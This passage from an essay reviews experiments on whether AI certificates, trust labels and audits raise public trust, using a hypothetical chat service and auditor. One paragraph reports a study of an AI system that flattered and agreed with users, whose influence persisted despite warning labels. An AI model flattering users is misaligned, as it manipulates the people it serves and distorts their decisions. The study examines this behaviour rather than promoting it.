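*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), however, reports an online experiment in which trust seals generally did not change how much participants trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. But experimenters can't randomly assign trust in an institution, and people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI. Participants wanted verification most, although they understood verification seals less well than the other seals.

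Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000. An online bank offered to invest as much of it as they liked, through one of four advisers:

- FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information about any checks.
- FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars.
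- FinBot with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences on risk.
- A human adviser with certified training.

Without any assurance, FinBot's average trust score was 3.16 out of 5, and participants gave it about €51,700. With the certificate, the figures were 3.06 and €54,500, and with the proof they were 3.04 and €56,000. All these differences could be due to chance. The human adviser received about €59,700, significantly more than the average for the three AI versions. A proof that covers every possible input is far stronger evidence than a certificate about procedures, so participants were not responding to the strength of the evidence.

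The study was small, but it probably didn't miss a large gain in trust. Given the spread of the answers, the certificate's true effect probably lies between −0.31 and +0.11 points. The top of that range is only about an eighth of a standard deviation, compared with two-thirds for trust in competence in the third experiment on labels. The result for money is less certain. The certificate could have led people to invest from about €5,000 less to €10,000 more, and the upper figure would matter to a bank.

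These two studies are not fully independent of each other, because Wischnewski worked on both.

### Why the results differ

The wording of the certificates may explain much of the conflict. FinBot's description said that TÜV had tested it and that it met the necessary standards, but warned that this did not ensure it worked correctly. In the third experiment on labels, participants read that a labelled system met the criteria for being considered trustworthy, with no such warning. The warning may have cancelled the reassurance, but this is only a plausible guess, because none of these experiments compared the same certificate with and without it.

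If the guess is right, certifiers may lose business by saying exactly what they tested. Calder could state on Lantern's certificate that it had tested 1,000 conversations about suicide and nothing else. That would narrow the expectations gap, but it might also remove most of the certificate's commercial value. Orrery would then have a reason to prefer an auditor with vaguer wording.

Another explanation is that labels help only systems that people doubt. Tausch and colleagues report that Wischnewski's team explained its 2024 result this way, describing a "tipping point" beyond which a label adds no trust. This explanation fits the large gains for MyJob, since people tend to distrust AI in recruitment. It fits FinBot less well, because FinBot scored barely above the middle of the trust scale without a certificate and so had plenty of room to gain.

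Familiarity with the certifier may help, but it was not enough to raise trust in a German case and was not needed in a UK one. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied university students who used AI-written study materials labelled as checked by an expert. The students trusted the expert, whom they knew from tutorials, and not the AI model. According to the study, a label from an unknown or anonymous checker may have less effect. However, TÜV is a familiar name in Germany, and its certificate did not raise trust in FinBot. In the UK, a label from an unnamed foundation did raise trust.

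Participants in these studies read about a label and rated the system minutes later, whereas someone who signs up for Lantern may see a badge for a second or not at all. The experiments therefore measure a certificate's effect on people who have noticed it, and its effect on ordinary users is probably smaller.

### Which certifier people prefer

In *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (2024), Blösser and Weihrauch examined who should issue certificates. They reviewed 16 earlier papers and found no agreement. Some proposed a government body, others proposed commercial firms, and a few would let companies certify themselves. They then ran an online experiment to measure consumers' approval of the certifiers these papers discussed most, in four areas of AI use. Government certifiers received the most approval, and non-profit certifiers received more than for-profit ones.

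Interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 ordinary users produced a slightly different ranking of certifiers. Both groups preferred independent certifiers, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the study, *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* (2026). The ordinary users put independent organisations and charities first because they expected them to be neutral. Government agencies came close behind because users associated them with law and consumer protection. Only one ordinary user supported certification by a private company.

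Ordinary users tended to take a certificate as a sign of trustworthiness, while experts first wanted to know how rigorous the process was. Ordinary users favoured rechecking the service every year, and experts favoured rechecking it after each update. The experts' preference makes much more sense for a service that changes as often as Lantern, but a scheme that followed it would have to explain to users why a certificate issued before the latest update no longer counts.

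A larger survey experiment, with 3,002 people, compared audits by who carried them out. Respondents rewarded companies for having an audit, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. This result supports external audits, but does not show who should write the standard they use.

The studies probably differ on who ranks first partly because of the options they offered. Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts to the government for testing AI, and the word "independent" probably helped. The studies also covered different jobs, since certifying a product is not quite the same as testing it. The interviews included only 30 people, so they can't establish a ranking for any wider population.

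The studies agree more about whom people trust least to check AI companies. People don't want companies to check themselves, and they are wary of for-profit certifiers. This is a problem for schemes such as Illinois's, in which the provider hires a private auditor. The label in the third experiment came from a foundation that specialised in assessing AI, and participants were not told that the companies had hired it. A label with the words "Orrery paid Calder to carry out this audit" might have raised trust much less.

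Approving of a certifier is also different from trusting what it certifies. To learn whether a government certificate raises trust in Lantern more than a charity's does, researchers would have to show people the two certificates and compare how much they trust the service.

### Whether trust follows quality

A certificate doesn't help users if it raises trust in good and bad services alike. *Certified But Imperfect* tested what happens when people discover for themselves how good a certified system is. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the experiment, 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either reliable or unreliable, and came with or without a certificate.

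Before using the system, people with a certified version trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and planned to watch it slightly less closely. After they used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust, and the system's reliability mattered most. A certified system that performed badly disappointed people more than an equally bad uncertified one, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

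The certificate had one benefit even for unreliable systems, because it made people more likely to accept correct advice. But this measure doesn't count the bad advice people accepted, so a participant who accepted all the system's advice would score perfectly.

The FinBot experiment had a similar second stage. Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that their investments had gained 10 per cent a year and the other half that they had lost 3 per cent a year. This news changed trust substantially, whereas the certificate and the proof had not.

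Experience can therefore correct the impression left by a misleading certificate, but only if users can see the failures. When they can't, as with Lantern's replies to other people in distress, that impression could last for years. Users also depend most on the auditor being right about these hidden failures.

A label can also stay in place after the checking behind it has lapsed. *Verified, not generated* warns that this may happen when AI material grows faster than the time available to check it, or when an update changes the model's output. Readers who trust the label then look less carefully themselves. The study proposes keeping a record of what was checked, who checked it and when. Lantern's entry on the approvals office's public list is a record of this kind.

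*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which some AI systems were bad and users could not tell which. In each round, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied the share of bad systems and how much participants could learn about each system. Some participants saw no information, some saw an accuracy score, and some also saw a score for the quality of the system's data, which indicated how well it would cope with new cases.

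Without any information about the systems, people used AI too little when few systems were bad and too much when many were. The accuracy score alone helped them avoid most of the bad systems, enough to offset a doubling in their number. The score helped less when bad systems made up most of the market. People who saw it did not hand over more decisions to AI overall.

Participants underused AI even when they had full information. In a market with many bad systems, those who saw both scores avoided the bad ones but handed only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. Their results were about 20 per cent worse than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that dislike of risk may be one reason.

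This experiment shows why average trust can be a poor measure of a certification scheme. If an approvals list led 1,000 people to leave a dangerous chat service and another 1,000 to join a safe one, average trust in AI might not change. A researcher who measured only that average would conclude that the list had achieved nothing.

People's questionnaire answers can also change when their behaviour doesn't. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) had people discuss a dilemma from their own lives with an AI system that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw a label warning them about this tendency or about its effects. The warnings lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would return, but the AI influenced them as much as it did people who saw no warning. The study tested warnings rather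 than certificates, but a certificate might also change what people say about a service more than how far they follow its advice.

### Election audits

Researchers have studied audits and public trust more closely in American elections. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a working draft by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023), reports experiments with a sample of 2,000 Americans. In one experiment, all participants read about a presidential election. Some also learned that an audit had confirmed the winner, and some of those learned that the audited count differed from the first count by either 0.02 or 1 per cent.

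Hearing that an audit had taken place did not raise people's confidence. Adding either figure slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but not that the election was secure or that officials had counted votes as voters intended. Only two of the nine comparisons were statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that the mere existence of an audit reassures people.

A second experiment tested which features of an audit matter. Participants repeatedly chose which of two counties had the more reliable election, and the researchers randomly varied six features. The table covers the four that describe the audit; the other two were the winner's party and the office at stake.

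| Feature of the audit | Raised confidence | No clear effect | Lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Posted publicly, or given to the media | – | Not shared with the public |
| Auditor | Outside contractor | State or local officials | – |
| Share of votes checked | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Difference from the first count | 10 ballots | None, or 100 ballots | – |

Publication reassured voters most, but the White House accord does not require it. The number of errors found had no consistent effect. An audit that found 100 miscounted ballots reassured people about as much as one that found none.

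This is good news for an auditor who worries that reporting faults will frighten the public. Users might not hold the missing ninth test against Orrery for long if Calder reported it openly. But the errors in the experiment were small, and people may reasonably ignore a few miscounted ballots that do not change the winner. Failing to give the crisis line can harm someone even if it happens only once in a thousand conversations. The result also means people judged the audits largely by procedure, so a well-presented audit could reassure them about a service with more faults than its rivals.

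Republicans and independents strongly preferred outside contractors, but Democrats trusted them less than officials. Jaffe and colleagues connect this to the disputed reviews of the 2020 election in Arizona and Wisconsin, for which Republican politicians hired outsiders. An outside auditor may seem partisan if one side chooses it. AI auditors could get the same reputation if, for instance, a president's allies picked the firms that examined his critics' companies.

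Of these studies, the election experiment comes closest to comparing a separate auditor with officials who also help make the rules. States often require the audits, local officials usually run the elections, and a contractor does neither. But the researchers did not tell participants who had written the audit rules. People may have preferred contractors because they had no part in running the election. That would be a preference for independence from the audited party, rather than for separation from the standard-setter.

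### The missing test of separation

None of the studies reviewed here varies who writes the standard separately from who checks compliance, so they provide no direct experimental evidence on whether separating the two roles raises public trust in AI.

In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants who saw the label read that a foundation's panel of experts had checked the system against criteria from a separate body, the European Commission's expert group. People trusted a system with this label more than a system without one. But because everyone who saw the label read the same description, the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted the system less if the foundation had also written the criteria. The share-price study of US company audits has the same limitation.

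A suitable experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could describe Lantern to four random groups, varying only whether the public agency or Calder wrote the standard and which of them checked compliance. Suppose the groups gave the following average trust scores, on a scale from 1 to 7 (the figures are invented).

| | Agency checks | Calder checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agency writes the standard | 4.6 | 4.5 |
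| Calder writes the standard | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Trust averages 4.4 in the two groups with separate roles and 4.2 in the two groups where one body does both, so separation raises trust by 0.2 points. In a study that included only the two groups where Calder does the checking, trust would be 0.7 points higher when the agency wrote the standard. The researchers might credit all of that difference to separation, but most of it would come from people's preference for a standard written by a public agency.

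If instead the agency always wrote the standard, trust in this example would fall by 0.1 points when Calder, a private firm, took over the checking. This comparison would matter most to a government that had already decided to write its own standard. Real figures might be quite different. If people worry that an agency will defend its own rules, trust could rise when Calder does the checking.

Judging by the spread of answers in the third experiment on labels, such a study would need about 1,130 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 points. That is not many more than the 846 in that experiment. Detecting an effect half as large would require about 4,500, which an online panel could still supply.

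The researchers should also ask participants afterwards who wrote the standard and who checked compliance, since such terms confused people in the British focus groups. If participants cannot say, a finding of no effect would show only that they had missed the difference, and people who saw a real badge on Lantern's website would probably miss it too.
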